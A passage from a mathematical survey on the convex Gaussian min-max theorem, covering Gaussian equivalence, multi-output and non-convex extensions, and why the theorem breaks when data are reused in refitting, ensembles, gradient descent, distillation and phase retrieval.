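where ζ is a vector of fresh Gaussian noise. The constants are μ₀ = E σ(Z), μ₁ = E Zσ(Z) and μ₂² = E σ(Z)² − μ₀² − μ₁². For the ReLU function, σ(v) = max(v, 0), they are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The non-linear part of the first layer therefore acts only as noise, and the network learns no more than a linear function of its input.

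The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and an odd σ, such as tanh. In simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, the nonlinear features and their Gaussian equivalents also gave nearly identical errors for ReLU. Given F, the equivalent features are Gaussian with covariance μ₁²FᵀF + μ₂²I, so the min-max theorem applies to them. *Random Features Model with General Convex Regularization* (2022) uses the theorem to derive learning curves for general convex penalties.

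Saeed and Montanari extended the equivalence to non-convex losses and to neural tangent features. These features come from linearising a two-layer network around its random starting weights, so they allow the first layer to move slightly. They tested the equivalence with 200 samples and a squared loss applied to tanh(θᵀx), which is not convex in θ. Training and test errors agreed closely with those for Gaussian features.

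The equivalence depends on the model being too small to learn curved functions. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, let n and p grow like d², which is enough to learn quadratic functions of the input. Consider fitting all products of two input coordinates to the target ((eᵀx)² − 1)/√2, where e is a single direction. The fitted function on a new input is close to

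a(Z₁² − 1)/√2 + bZ₂,

with independent standard Gaussian numbers Z₁ = eᵀx and Z₂. The first part has a skewed, chi-squared distribution that no Gaussian model reproduces. If the target is instead a quadratic function spread over many directions, the first part becomes Gaussian too.

Wen and colleagues used ReLU features with d = 50 and 1,250 samples to compare two targets for which the Gaussian model makes identical predictions. One target depended on a single direction and the other was spread out. The predictions were right for the spread-out target with every loss they tried, but for the single-direction target only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared.

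Their remedy is to keep the function of eᵀx unchanged and make only the remaining features Gaussian. The calculation for informative labels treated the component of the data along the signal in the same way. Wen and colleagues proved that this conditional model gives the correct errors for a large class of losses and targets. The CGMT can still be used to analyze it.

### Rows from different sources

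If all rows share a covariance Σ, the data matrix is GΣ^(1/2), and a change of variables restores independent entries. This fails when, for example, several instruments measure the same quantity with different feature covariances. Let source ℓ contribute the matrix G_ℓΣ_ℓ^(1/2), for ℓ = 1, …, k, with its own block u_ℓ of dual variables. The random part of the primary problem is

Σ_ℓ u_ℓᵀG_ℓΣ_ℓ^(1/2)w.

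Akhtiamov and colleagues replace it with

Σ_ℓ { ‖Σ_ℓ^(1/2)w‖ g_ℓᵀu_ℓ + ‖u_ℓ‖ h_ℓᵀΣ_ℓ^(1/2)w },

using a separate pair of Gaussian vectors for each source. The comparison still works because the matrices G_ℓ are independent. The difference in covariances is a sum over sources of the same products as before.

With k sources, the proof adds one scalar Gaussian per source, and all of them are negative with probability 2^(−k). The factor 2 in the theorem therefore becomes 2^k. This matters little for a few sources, but it makes the bound useless if every sample is its own source.

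The broken sensor is a case with k = 2, where the covariances are 0 and 2I. The blank records contribute only noise, which does not depend on w. The working half leaves the function

√(n/2)·√(2α² + σ²) − α√(2p),

and its minimum is at α² = σ²γ/(1 − 2γ), the correct error. So a mixture of Gaussian sources can break universality and still have an exact solution, provided we know which source each row came from.

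For regression with general covariances, the limit is given by a saddle problem with four scalars per source. Akhtiamov and colleagues simulated three sources with 100 samples each and 50, 100 or 150 parameters, and the results closely matched the predicted limit.

In one classification model, each of the two classes is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction except one. That direction is random, differs between the classes, and has very large variance. For a squared loss with a ridge penalty, the formula suggests that these directions hardly affect the classification error, because each is only one of p directions. In a simulation with 700 parameters and 300 samples, the error was nearly the same with and without them, although the variance along them was thousands of times larger than in other directions.

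### Several outputs from the same data

A model may predict K numbers for each sample, as when one regression forecasts rainfall at K weather stations. Its errors form a p × K matrix W and its dual variables an n × K matrix U. The random term is

Tr(UᵀGW) = u₁ᵀGw₁ + … + u_KᵀGw_K,

with the same matrix G in every term. Bosch and Panahi (2025), in *A Novel Convex Gaussian Min Max Theorem for Repeated Features*, propose the auxiliary term

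Tr[(WᵀW)^(1/2)G₁U] + Tr[(UᵀU)^(1/2)H₁W],

where G₁ is a K × n and H₁ a K × p matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The norms of w and u have become K × K matrices, and for K = 1 the expression is the usual one.

Gordon's inequality does not justify this replacement. With P = WᵀW and Q = UᵀU, and a Gaussian correction term that matches the variances, the difference in covariances is

Tr[(P^(1/2)P′^(1/2) − WᵀW′)(Q′^(1/2)Q^(1/2) − U′ᵀU)].

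For K = 1 this is the familiar product of two non-negative numbers, but for K = 2 it can have either sign. For example, if W and U are 2 × 2 identity matrices and W′ and U′ are rotations by 60 degrees, it equals −1 when the two rotations go in opposite directions and 2 when they go in the same direction.

Bosch and Panahi instead interpolate between the two problems and argue that a softened version of the min-max value stops changing as the softening disappears. They state that the expected optimal values are equal in every dimension when ψ is strictly convex-concave. This cannot hold as stated, because for n = p = K = 1 and ψ = w + w²/2 − u²/2, on wide enough intervals, the expected values are −0.328 for the primary problem and −0.308 for the auxiliary one. The result is more plausible in large dimensions, where their simulations of the two problems match.

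The matrix version predicts all of WᵀW, including the inner products between errors, which the ordinary theorem cannot predict. Fitting ridge regression to the same data and labels with two different penalties is an example with K = 2. With 1,000 samples, 500 parameters and σ = ‖θ₀‖ = 1, a fit with almost no penalty has squared error 1 and the best ridge fit has 0.41. The inner product of their errors is also 0.41, so the average of the two fits has squared error 0.56.

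Bosch and Panahi treat other patterns of repetition by writing the data matrix as Σ_k A_kᵀG̃B_k, where G̃ has independent Gaussian entries and the fixed matrices A_k and B_k determine where its copies appear. This covers regression with complex numbers and convolution, in which a model applies the same weights to shifted pieces of its input.

### Non-convex losses

When the loss is not convex, conjugating it twice gives its convex hull and changes the problem. One can avoid this by making the vector v of fitted minus observed values a separate variable, which leads to

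min over w and v, max over u of { uᵀ(Gw − z − v) + Σᵢ ℓ(vᵢ) } + λR(θ₀ + w).

If the payoff is not convex in v, only the lower-tail bound applies, but the localisation argument also needs the upper-tail bound. Universality does not help, because it extends a Gaussian result to other data but does not provide the Gaussian result itself. Gradient descent may also stop at a local minimum, which a comparison of optimal values does not describe.

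Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2025), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, count the local minima instead. Their model has Gaussian features and k parameter vectors, with k fixed as n and p grow. The loss on each sample depends only on the label and the inner products of the features with the k parameter vectors. The model covers classification into k + 1 classes and two-layer networks with k hidden units.

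Every local minimum of a smooth objective is a zero of its gradient. The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of zeros of a smooth Gaussian process. In one dimension, for a process z(t), it is

∫ q_t(0) · E[ |z′(t)| given z(t) = 0 ] dt,

where q_t is the probability density of z(t). In higher dimensions the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces |z′(t)|, and most of the work lies in estimating it with random matrix theory. Asgari and colleagues construct a Gaussian process whose zeros correspond one to one with the stationary points of the training objective. They then bound the expected number of local minima whose coefficients and scores have given distributions. The bound has the form exp(−nΦ), with an explicit rate Φ.

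By Markov's inequality, the expected number also bounds the probability that any such minimum exists. If Φ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the probability is at most about e^(−50), ignoring lower-order terms in the exponent. If Φ is zero for one pair of distributions and positive for all others, then with high probability every local minimum has nearly those distributions, and its error can be computed from them.

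Asgari and colleagues prove that this happens for strictly convex problems. Their result gives exact limits for multinomial regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, and proves some previously conjectured formulas.

The bound holds for non-convex losses, but Φ may be negative. The bound then allows the expected number of local minima to grow exponentially. A few rare datasets with very many local minima can dominate this average, so a negative Φ does not show that a typical dataset has any local minimum of that kind. Asgari and colleagues leave to a companion paper the conditions under which Φ determines a unique answer for non-convex losses, including those of two-layer networks.

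## Why does the argument break at the second stage of training?

Every result so far concerns a single fit, in which the matrix G is independent of everything else in the problem. A second stage of training on the same data breaks this independence. In the simplest example, we know the right answer without any theory.

### Refitting the residuals

In least squares with γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the error w₁ of the first fit has squared norm σ²γ/(1 − γ) = 1, and the residual vector r = σz − Gw₁ has squared length close to σ²n(1 − γ). A second stage fits least squares to the residuals, using the same matrix G, and adds the result d to the first fit. Boosting similarly fits each new model to the errors of the earlier ones.

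The second fit minimises ‖r − Gd‖. Least-squares residuals are orthogonal to every column of G, so Gᵀr = 0 and

‖r − Gd‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖Gd‖².

The minimum is at d = 0. The second stage changes nothing, and the total error stays at 1.

Suppose we instead treat G as fresh at the second stage. Then r is a noise vector with variance σ²(1 − γ) per sample, the true coefficients are zero, and the scalar problem is

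min over α ≥ 0 of √n·√(α² + σ²(1 − γ)) − α√p.

Its solution is α² = σ²(1 − γ)·γ/(1 − γ) = σ²γ, so the predicted update has squared norm 0.5. With a fresh matrix, d would also point in a random direction relative to w₁, so their inner product would be negligible. The predicted total error is therefore

σ²γ/(1 − γ) + σ²γ = 1.5,

when the truth is 1.0.

The predicted optimal value is also wrong. For n = 1,000, the calculation gives a final residual length of σ(1 − γ)√n ≈ 15.8, but the true length is still 22.4. If we kept refitting under the same false assumption, the predicted residuals would shrink to zero and the predicted error would climb to σ²/(1 − γ) = 2, while the actual residuals and error would stay the same.

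The error of 1.5 comes from pairing the old residuals with unrelated rows of features. A sensible analyst with 1,000 new samples would instead compute the first model's residuals on those samples. These residuals would contain w₁, so the second fit would correct for w₁, leaving the error of least squares on the new samples alone, which is again 1.

Treating G as fresh in the second stage can give the wrong answer even when the true update is not zero. Let ‖θ₀‖ = 1, n = 1,000 and p = 500, and suppose both stages use ridge regression with its best penalty, λ = 500. The first fit has error 0.414. The known eigenvalue distribution of GᵀG gives a squared norm of 0.088 for the second update and a total error of 0.503. Treating G as fresh gives 0.146 and 0.561.

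### The payoff contains the data

In min-max form, the second least-squares fit is

min over d, max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of { uᵀGd − uᵀr }.

The theorem applies only when the payoff does not depend on G, but here the payoff is −uᵀr, and r depends on G. The thresholds in Gordon's inequality would then vary with the random matrix whose entries they are supposed to bound. The example satisfies every other condition and the conclusion is still false, so this is a limit of the theorem and not just of its proof.

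The localisation argument fails for the same reason. It needs a forbidden set chosen independently of G, but to locate the total error ‖w₁ + d‖ we would have to forbid a set of vectors d that depends on w₁, and therefore on G.

Sometimes a change of variables removes the dependence on the first solution. With w = w₁ + d, the objective above becomes uᵀGw − σuᵀz, which no longer contains w₁. This is the original regression, and the theorem correctly gives a total error of 1. For the ridge version, the same substitution leaves the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₁‖², which still contains w₁. The ridge version is a step of the proximal point method, which minimises a loss plus a penalty on the distance from the previous iterate. Celentano, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *State evolution beyond first-order methods I*, use that method to introduce saddle updates, steps that each solve a whole min-max problem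 containing G. They call the dependence of earlier iterates on the data "a key barrier".

Proving the prediction for every possible w₁ at once would avoid the problem, but this approach gives only a bound with a loose constant, the kind of bound the theorem was supposed to replace. The approach worked for the Lasso penalty λ because a fine grid on an interval was enough, but w₁ has p coordinates, so a fine grid has exponentially many points in p. For an error of ε in the value per sample, the theorem's failure probability is about exp(−cnε²) for some constant c. When p is proportional to n, adding up the failure probabilities over the grid gives a useful bound only if ε stays above a fixed constant.

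### The matrix is no longer Gaussian

A more promising idea is to condition on the first solution. Once we hold w₁, r and the noise z fixed, the second payoff is a fixed function. The price is that G no longer has independent Gaussian entries, because we now know that

Gw₁ = σz − r and Gᵀr = 0.

If someone had chosen w₁ and r before drawing G, these would be ordinary linear constraints on a Gaussian matrix. Gaussian conditioning then rewrites the matrix as

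G = (σz − r)w₁ᵀ/‖w₁‖² + P_r G̃ P_w,

where G̃ is a fresh Gaussian matrix, P_r removes the component along r, and P_w removes the component along w₁. The known part causes no trouble, since it adds a term to the payoff that is linear in each variable. Both parts have columns orthogonal to r, so the second least-squares update comes out as exactly zero. The false prediction of 1.5 came from discarding the constraint Gᵀr = 0. That constraint is only 500 equations on 500,000 random numbers, but the second fit depends on exactly those 500.

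However, w₁ and r are not fixed in advance. They solve a problem that contains G, and this changes the conditional distribution further. For example, let a and b be independent standard Gaussian numbers, and suppose the equation ax = b has the solution x = 1, so that a = b. If we condition on a − b = 0, then a is Gaussian with variance ½. If we condition on b/a = 1, then a has density proportional to |a|exp(−a²), and the mean of a² is 1. The two differ because when a is small, a tiny change in b moves the solution a long way, so the solution rarely lands close to 1.

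For least squares, the same effect multiplies the Gaussian density by the determinant of GᵀG. For linear programs, *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* derives the factor as a product of squared determinants, one for each earlier round. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem does not cover the reweighted matrix, and neither does Gordon's theorem, the more general inequality behind it. Gordon's theorem, as stated in *Gordon's inequality and condition numbers in conic optimization* (2014), compares only two families of mean-zero Gaussian variables.

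This obstacle is a mild limitation of the theorem as stated. For linear programs, the relative entropy between the true conditional distribution and the Gaussian one, a measure of how far apart they are, grows only like the logarithm of the dimension. One can therefore generate a matrix from each distribution jointly, so that the two differ by a vanishing fraction of their size, and apply the theorem to the Gaussian one. Celentano and colleagues leave the determinant out of their formula for the conditional distribution, as if the earlier solutions had been fixed in advance. The bound for linear programs suggests that this omission does not change the limits they derive.

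Before this calculation, the workaround was to use the comparison once and then switch methods. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) applies Gordon's inequality to a single linear program, then rounds the solution with random-walk steps, whose analysis needs weaker assumptions about the data distribution. Its guarantee at zero margin holds up to 0.1 patterns per weight, although solutions exist up to about 0.833.

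### Two solutions from one dataset

Even if we could handle each stage separately, the theorem would not give us the overlap of two solutions, meaning the inner product of their errors. Two ridge fits with the best penalty from the example above each have error 0.414. If both use the same 1,000 samples, they are identical, and the inner product of their errors is also 0.414. If they use separate sets of 1,000 samples, their errors share only the shrinkage, which is 0.414θ₀ on average, and the inner product is 0.414² ≈ 0.172. Averaging the two fits leaves the error at 0.414 in the first case and lowers it to 0.293 in the second. Applied to each fit in turn, the theorem gives the same predictions in both cases, so those predictions cannot determine the overlap.

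Ridge regression happens to offer a way around this. Let V(λ) be the minimum of ½‖y − Gθ‖² + (λ/2)‖θ‖². If θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the fits to the same data with penalties λ₁ and λ₂, then

θ̂₁·θ̂₂ = 2(V(λ₂) − V(λ₁))/(λ₂ − λ₁).

The right-hand side contains only optimal values, which the theorem does predict. For example, V is about 250 with almost no penalty and about 500 at λ = 500, so the two fitted vectors have inner product 2 × 250/500 = 1. Applied to each fit separately, the theorem gives their inner products with θ₀ as 1 and 0.586. The inner product of the errors is therefore 1 − 1 − 0.586 + 1 = 0.414, which matches the earlier value from the matrix version of the theorem. The identity relies on both the loss and the penalty being squared, so it does not carry over to the Lasso or logistic regression.

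Overlaps determine how much one gains from an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2022), in *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners*, studied K models trained separately on the same labelled samples, each with its own random first layer. On a new input, let ρ be the variance of the target, m the covariance between the target and one model's prediction, q₀ the variance of one prediction, and q₁ the covariance between two models' predictions. Expanding the square gives the mean squared error of the average:

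ρ − 2m + q₁ + (q₀ − q₁)/K.

An analysis of one model gives ρ, m and q₀, but not q₁. If ρ = 1, m = 0.6 and q₀ = 0.8, a single model has error 0.6. An average of ten models then has error 0.6 if q₁ = 0.8, and 0.24 if q₁ = 0.4.

For ridge regression with a tiny penalty, Loureiro and colleagues found that a single model's error becomes very large when the number of features equals the number of samples, and that q₀ alone causes this. The error of a very large ensemble stays smooth there. When the features far outnumber the samples, q₁ approaches q₀ and averaging the models no longer helps.

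For classifiers, the overlap also determines how often two models disagree. If their scores are Gaussian with mean zero and correlation q₁/q₀, their predicted signs differ on a fraction arccos(q₁/q₀)/π of inputs. The fraction is 14% for a correlation of 0.9 and 33% for 0.5, even if both models are equally accurate.

Loureiro and colleagues write that Gaussian comparison methods "fall short" for ensembles with general convex losses and penalties, and they prove their formulas with approximate message passing instead. A joint problem for two fits fails Gordon's covariance condition, as we saw earlier. Conditioning on the first fit to find the second's overlap with it also fails, because the conditioned data matrix is no longer Gaussian.

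The overlap also matters when one fit corrects another. Suppose a hospital wants the average recovery score of all its patients, but some never report theirs. One regression predicts the score from the patients' measurements, and another predicts who reports. A standard estimate combining the two has an error at most of the order of the product of the regressions' errors. In classical statistics that product goes to zero as the sample grows, but in the proportional regime it does not. Celentano and Wainwright (2023), in *Challenges of the inconsistency regime*, simulated this problem with up to 1,000 samples and p = 0.07n. When ridge regression predicted the score, every estimate they compared had a bias that did not shrink with more data, including those that fitted the two models on separate parts of the data.

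Their remedy adjusts for the joint errors of the two regressions. It gives a consistent estimate of the average even when p exceeds n, without splitting the sample. The proof relies on the CGMT, so the theorem can still be part of a longer argument about several fits, despite the gap in its conclusion.

### Fits inside other fits

Another idea is to write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem and apply the theorem once. In retraining on pseudo-labels, for example, a first model labels the data and a second model trains on those labels. The single problem is then to find the θ₂ that minimises the second loss, subject to θ₁ being the minimiser of the first.

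If the first stage is least squares, we can replace "θ₁ is the minimiser" with the equations r = y − Gθ₁ and Gᵀr = 0. These constraints are linear in θ₁ and r, so they preserve convexity. But each adds another term containing G to the min-max objective, and the theorem allows only one such term, uᵀGw.

Convexity also fails when the first stage is a Lasso. At the Lasso solution, the correlation between a feature and the residuals, divided by λ, equals 1 if the feature's coefficient is positive and lies between −1 and 1 if the coefficient is zero. So the coefficient and the scaled correlation can both be 1, or both be 0, but they cannot both be ½, the midpoint, because a positive coefficient requires a scaled correlation of 1. Pseudo-labels of ±1 are another source of non-convexity, because they jump when a score changes sign.

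The usual proof fails without convexity, which it needs only to exchange the minimum and the maximum. The theorem's statement also does not cover repeated copies of G.

We can also treat each stage as a separate problem. In phase retrieval, the task is to recover θ₀ from the absolute values |xᵢᵀθ₀|. A classic algorithm takes the missing signs from its current fit, runs least squares on the signed values, and repeats. Celentano and colleagues write each round, with a ridge-type penalty, as its own convex-concave problem. This removes the nesting, but each round's payoff depends on the earlier rounds, and therefore on G.

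This dependence is strong for pseudo-labels. Suppose the original labels are coin flips, and a least-squares fit with γ = 0.5 assigns new labels to its own training samples. Each fitted score is γ times the sample's original label plus nearly Gaussian noise of variance γ(1 − γ). The new label therefore matches the old one with probability P(Z < √(γ/(1 − γ))), which is 84%. On fresh samples, the model's predictions would match coin-flip labels half the time. Retraining on these pseudo-labels would preserve most of the noise that the first model memorised.

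### Gradient steps and early stopping

A run of gradient descent that stops early has not minimised the training loss, and the theorem describes only minimisers. This looks like a complete mismatch, but each gradient step does minimise something. For the squared loss and step size η, let e_t = Gθ_t − y be the fitted minus observed values at step t. The next iterate minimises, over θ,

e_tᵀGθ + ‖θ − θ_t‖²/(2η).

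This has the form the theorem requires, with the set S_u reduced to the single point e_t. For the first step from θ = 0 on pure noise, y = σz, that point is −σz, which is independent of G. The theorem therefore applies, and it correctly predicts that the step, ησGᵀz, has length about ησ√(np).

From the second step on, e_t and θ_t depend on G, so the theorem no longer applies. An early-stopped run has the same problem when we write it as a single fit. With A = GᵀG and a small enough step size, t steps from zero give the minimiser of

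½‖y − Gθ‖² + ½θᵀMθ, with M = A[(I − (I − ηA)ᵗ)⁻¹ − I].

Ridge regression has the same form with M = λI. Early stopping therefore acts as a penalty, but one that depends on G.

So the claim that gradient descent solves no optimisation problem is too strong, and the obstacle is again the reuse of G. After the least-squares fit from the start of this section, a gradient step of size 1/n on the same data is exactly zero, while a fresh matrix would give a step of squared norm σ²γ(1 − γ) = 0.25. Conditioning is simpler for gradient descent than for a full fit, because each step only multiplies G or its transpose by a vector that is already known. The constraints on G are therefore linear, and the part of G that these products don't determine stays exactly Gaussian, with no determinant factor.

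## Which sequential procedures can be reduced to single problems?

Some sequential procedures avoid reusing G, so the theorem applies to them directly. If training runs to convergence, we can analyse the problem that its limit solves. If each stage has its own data, we can treat the results of earlier stages as fixed. If every step draws new samples, we can apply the theorem once per step.

### Running the algorithm to its limit

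Gradient descent on the squared loss changes θ by a multiple of Gᵀ(y − Gθ), which is a combination of the rows of G. The iterates therefore never leave the starting point θ_s plus the span of those rows. When p exceeds n, the limit fits the data exactly, and it is the exact fit closest to θ_s. It solves a single problem:

min over θ, max over u of { uᵀ(Gθ − y) + ½‖θ − θ_s‖² }.

Gradient descent on least squares, started from zero, converges to the minimum-norm fit, whose error we already know. Logistic regression on separable data tends to the max-margin direction because the samples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient as the weights grow. At ‖w‖ = 20, a sample with a normalized margin of 0.5 influences the gradient about 22,000 times as much as a sample with a normalized margin of 1.

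The price is that we learn nothing about the path, and the best model may lie on it. Take γ = 2 and ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1, where the minimum-norm fit has squared error 1.5. One gradient step from zero gives θ = ηGᵀy/n, with squared error

1 − 2η + η²(1 + γ + γσ²) = 1 − 2η + 5η².

One step of size η = 0.2 reduces the error from 1 to 0.8, close to the 0.78 of the best ridge fit. Further steps of the same size converge to the minimum-norm fit, whose error is 1.5.

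### How long boosting takes

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, treats each feature as a weak classifier. It starts with equal weights on all samples. At each step it finds the feature with the largest weighted correlation with the labels, changes that feature's coefficient, and lowers the weights of the samples that the feature classifies correctly. On separable data with small enough steps, it approaches the classifier with the largest ℓ1 margin,

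κ_n = max over ‖θ‖₁ ≤ 1 of minᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀθ.

Liang and Sur prove that √p·κ_n converges to a constant κ*, which they compute from three scalar equations. When the labels are coin flips and γ = 2, κ* is about 1.63.

They also bound the number of steps needed, using an argument that doesn't involve the theorem. If no feature value exceeds M in size and the step size is suitably small, then about 2M²log(n)/(ε²κ_n²) steps bring the margin within a fraction ε of its maximum. This holds for any separable dataset, but it is of little use until we know κ_n, which the theorem provides. For Gaussian features M² grows like log n, and the sufficient number of steps becomes

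12γ·n log²n / (κ*²ε²).

With 1,000 samples, coin-flip labels, γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 43 million steps, each changing one coefficient. This is an upper bound on the number needed, so boosting may converge much sooner. In Liang and Sur's example with logistic labels, κ*/√γ increases with γ, so with n fixed the bound falls as features are added.

The same argument gives an upper bound of 12p·log²p/κ*² on the number of features boosting uses by the time it first classifies every training sample correctly. This bound is larger than p in this example and for all large p, so it provides no evidence that the classifier is sparse.

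In Liang and Sur's simulations with 400 samples, the margin and test error closely matched the predictions. Liang and Sur found the max-margin classifier by linear programming, so the simulations test the formulas for the limit but not how fast boosting reaches it. Practitioners often stop boosting early because long runs can overfit noisy data, and the limit cannot be used to decide when to stop.

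### New data for each stage

Suppose we fit ridge regression to half of the samples, and then fit the other half with a penalty on the squared distance from the first fit, θ₁. The theorem applies to the second stage because θ₁ is independent of the second half's data matrix and can be treated as fixed. The second fit is an ordinary ridge regression whose unknown is θ₀ − θ₁, where θ₀ is the true parameter vector.

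With the best penalties, the error is 0.618 after the first stage and 0.432 after the second. A single ridge fit to all 1,000 samples has an error of 0.414, so splitting the data raises the error only slightly here. We can also predict the overlap of the two errors, because the set in the localisation argument can now depend on θ₁.

Fine-tuning often has this structure already. It continues training a model from parameters learned on other data, so there is nothing to split. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2024), in *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models*, analyse fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few randomly chosen samples per step. When p exceeds n, it ends at the exact fit nearest to the pretrained vector θ_s. Let E = ‖θ_s − θ₀‖² be the error before fine-tuning. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the error afterwards is

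(1 − 1/γ)E + σ²/(γ − 1).

This is the formula for the minimum-norm fit, with E in place of ‖θ₀‖². The fit removes the part of the old error that lies in the n directions spanned by its data, and adds noise.

With 1,000 parameters, an initial error of E = 1 and label noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, fine-tuning on 100 samples lowers the error to 0.93, and on 500 samples to 0.75. With 800 samples the error rises to 1.20, because fitting noisy labels exactly is most harmful when the number of samples n is close to the number of parameters p. The error is lowest, at σ(2√E − σ), when the ratio γ = p/n is √E/(√E − σ). If σ² is at least E, fine-tuning to an exact fit does not help at any sample size.

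Ghane and colleagues also cover features with unequal variances, assuming that the pretrained error is spread evenly over the directions after scaling by their variances. The error after fine-tuning is then always larger than the formula above gives. Only the means and covariances of the features affect the result. In simulations with 1,000 parameters, the error matched the prediction for Gaussian, binary and chi-squared features.

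For classification, they fit the ±1 labels by least squares, starting from a rescaled pretrained classifier. Suppose the two classes are round Gaussian clouds, the pretrained classifier is wrong on 30% of new samples, and there are twice as many parameters as samples. If the clouds are far enough apart that the best classifier is wrong on 5.7% of samples, fine-tuning lowers the error to about 20%. If the clouds overlap so much that the best classifier is wrong on 26%, fine-tuning raises the error to about 39%.

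### Learning from another model's labels

In knowledge distillation, a student model trains on labels from a teacher model. When the teacher is weaker, researchers call this weak-to-strong training. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear version with more parameters than samples. The teacher is a vector θ_s, perhaps fitted to earlier data. The student receives n new inputs with labels xᵢᵀθ_s plus noise of variance σ², and finds the minimum-norm fit.

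Let the features have variances s₁, …, s_p, and let t be the implicit penalty from the discussion of interpolation, which solves n = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + t). The student recovers a share rⱼ = sⱼ/(sⱼ + t) of the teacher's j-th coefficient. With Ω = (1/n)Σⱼ rⱼ², a rearrangement of their formula for the student's prediction error, not counting the noise in new labels, is

Σⱼ sⱼ(rⱼθ_sⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)² + (Ω/(1 − Ω))·(σ² + Σⱼ sⱼ(1 − rⱼ)²θ_sⱼ²).

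The first sum compares what the student recovers with the truth. The signal the student fails to recover acts like extra label noise in the second part. The probability of a deviation of more than ε from this value is at most Cp·exp(−pε⁴/C), the kind of bound that localisation usually gives.

Minimising the formula over θ_s gives the best possible teacher, and in general this is not the truth. Its j-th coefficient is

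θ₀ⱼ / ( rⱼ + (Ω/(1 − Ω))·(1 − rⱼ)²/rⱼ ).

The best teacher amplifies a coefficient when rⱼ > Ω and shrinks it when rⱼ < Ω. A teacher that can only copy or drop coefficients should drop those with (1 − rⱼ)² > 1 − Ω.

For example, let 500 features have variance 1 and another 500 have variance 1/16, with n = 500. Then t = 0.25, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and Ω = 0.68. Let the true coefficients all have equal size, with ‖θ₀‖² = 2 and σ = 0.2.

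| Teacher | Strong coefficients | Weak coefficients | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | × 1 | × 1 | 0.335 |
| Drops weak features | × 1 | × 0 | 0.273 |
| Best possible | × 1.10 | × 0.14 | 0.263 |

The student would recover only a fifth of each weak coefficient, and the unrecovered part would add error to its estimates of the strong ones, so it does better with labels that leave out the weak features.

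This advantage disappears when all features have the same variance, or when n exceeds p. The truth is then the best teacher. With equal unit variances, the student's error is

(n/p)·(teacher's error) + (1 − n/p)‖θ₀‖² + σ²/(γ − 1).

If the teacher and student each learn from 500 samples, with 1,000 parameters, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and σ = 0.2, the teacher's error is 0.54 and the student's is 0.81. The student's error would have been 0.54 if it had trained on 500 true labels.

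For the general two-stage problem, Ildiz and colleagues apply Han and Xu's description of the minimum-norm fit twice. The main technical step is to show that the teacher's norm stays bounded, which makes the second application valid.

Even the best teacher does not change how quickly the student's error falls as n grows. Ildiz and colleagues assume that the variances decay like j^(−α) and the signal in each feature like j^(−β), with α and β above 1, and that the noise shrinks with n. With either the best teacher's labels or true labels, the error then falls like n^(−(β−1)) when β < 2α + 1 and like n^(−2α) when β > 2α + 1. For example, when β = 1.5, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

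Ildiz and colleagues found less benefit in an experiment with neural networks than the linear theory allows. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images labeled by small three-layer networks. The students were more accurate than their teachers but less accurate than the same network trained on true labels. Ildiz and colleagues attribute this gap to the teachers not selecting features as the ideal teacher would.

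### New samples at every step

An algorithm with many steps can also use new samples each time. Chandrasekher, Pananjady and Thrampoulidis (2021), in *Sharp global convergence guarantees for iterative nonconvex optimization*, use the theorem to follow such algorithms. One of their examples is the phase-retrieval algorithm from the previous section, known as alternating minimisation. Let yᵢ = |xᵢᵀθ₀| and ‖θ₀‖ = 1. From the current vector θ_t, the algorithm computes

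θ_{t+1} = the minimiser over θ of ‖Gθ − sgn(Gθ_t) ⊙ y‖,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and G contains n new samples.

The payoff still depends on G, through the signs and through y. But it does so only through Gθ_t and Gθ₀, and both θ_t and θ₀ are now fixed vectors. As with informative labels in classification, we separate the part of G acting on these two directions from the rest and apply the theorem to the rest. Let a be the component of the next vector along θ₀, c its component along the part of θ_t perpendicular to θ₀, and ν the length of what remains. With Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ independent standard Gaussian numbers and ϑ the angle between θ_t and θ₀, let

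S = |Z₁|·sgn(Z₁ cos ϑ + Z₂ sin ϑ),

which stands for a signed observation. The scalar problem is

min over a, c and ν ≥ 0 of max( 0, √E[(S − aZ₁ − cZ₂ − νZ₃)²] − ν√γ ).

This has the same form as the least-squares example, with the part of S that Z₁ and Z₂ cannot explain playing the role of noise. The solution is

a = 1 − (2ϑ − sin 2ϑ)/π, c = (2/π)sin²ϑ, ν² = (γ/(1 − γ))·(1 − a² − c²).

The new perpendicular component has length b = √(c² + ν²), and the new angle satisfies tan ϑ = b/a. The two numbers at each step therefore determine the two at the next, so we can iterate the formulas without any data.

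With infinitely many samples per step, ν is zero. Near the solution, c is about 2ϑ²/π, so the error is roughly squared at each step. With finitely many samples, the current vector gives the wrong sign to a fraction ϑ/π of them, and the observations with wrong signs have size ϑ or less. These sign errors act as noise with variance of order ϑ³, so the new error is of order ϑ^(3/2). Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges with exponent 3/2.

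They compare it with subgradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the squared difference between yᵢ and |xᵢᵀθ|. With step size ½ it behaves identically for infinitely many samples. For finite n its error shrinks only by a constant factor per step, about √γ near the solution. The table iterates the formulas for 20 samples per parameter, starting from a unit vector with a = 0.2:

| Step | Infinitely many samples | Alternating minimisation | Subgradient descent |
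|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
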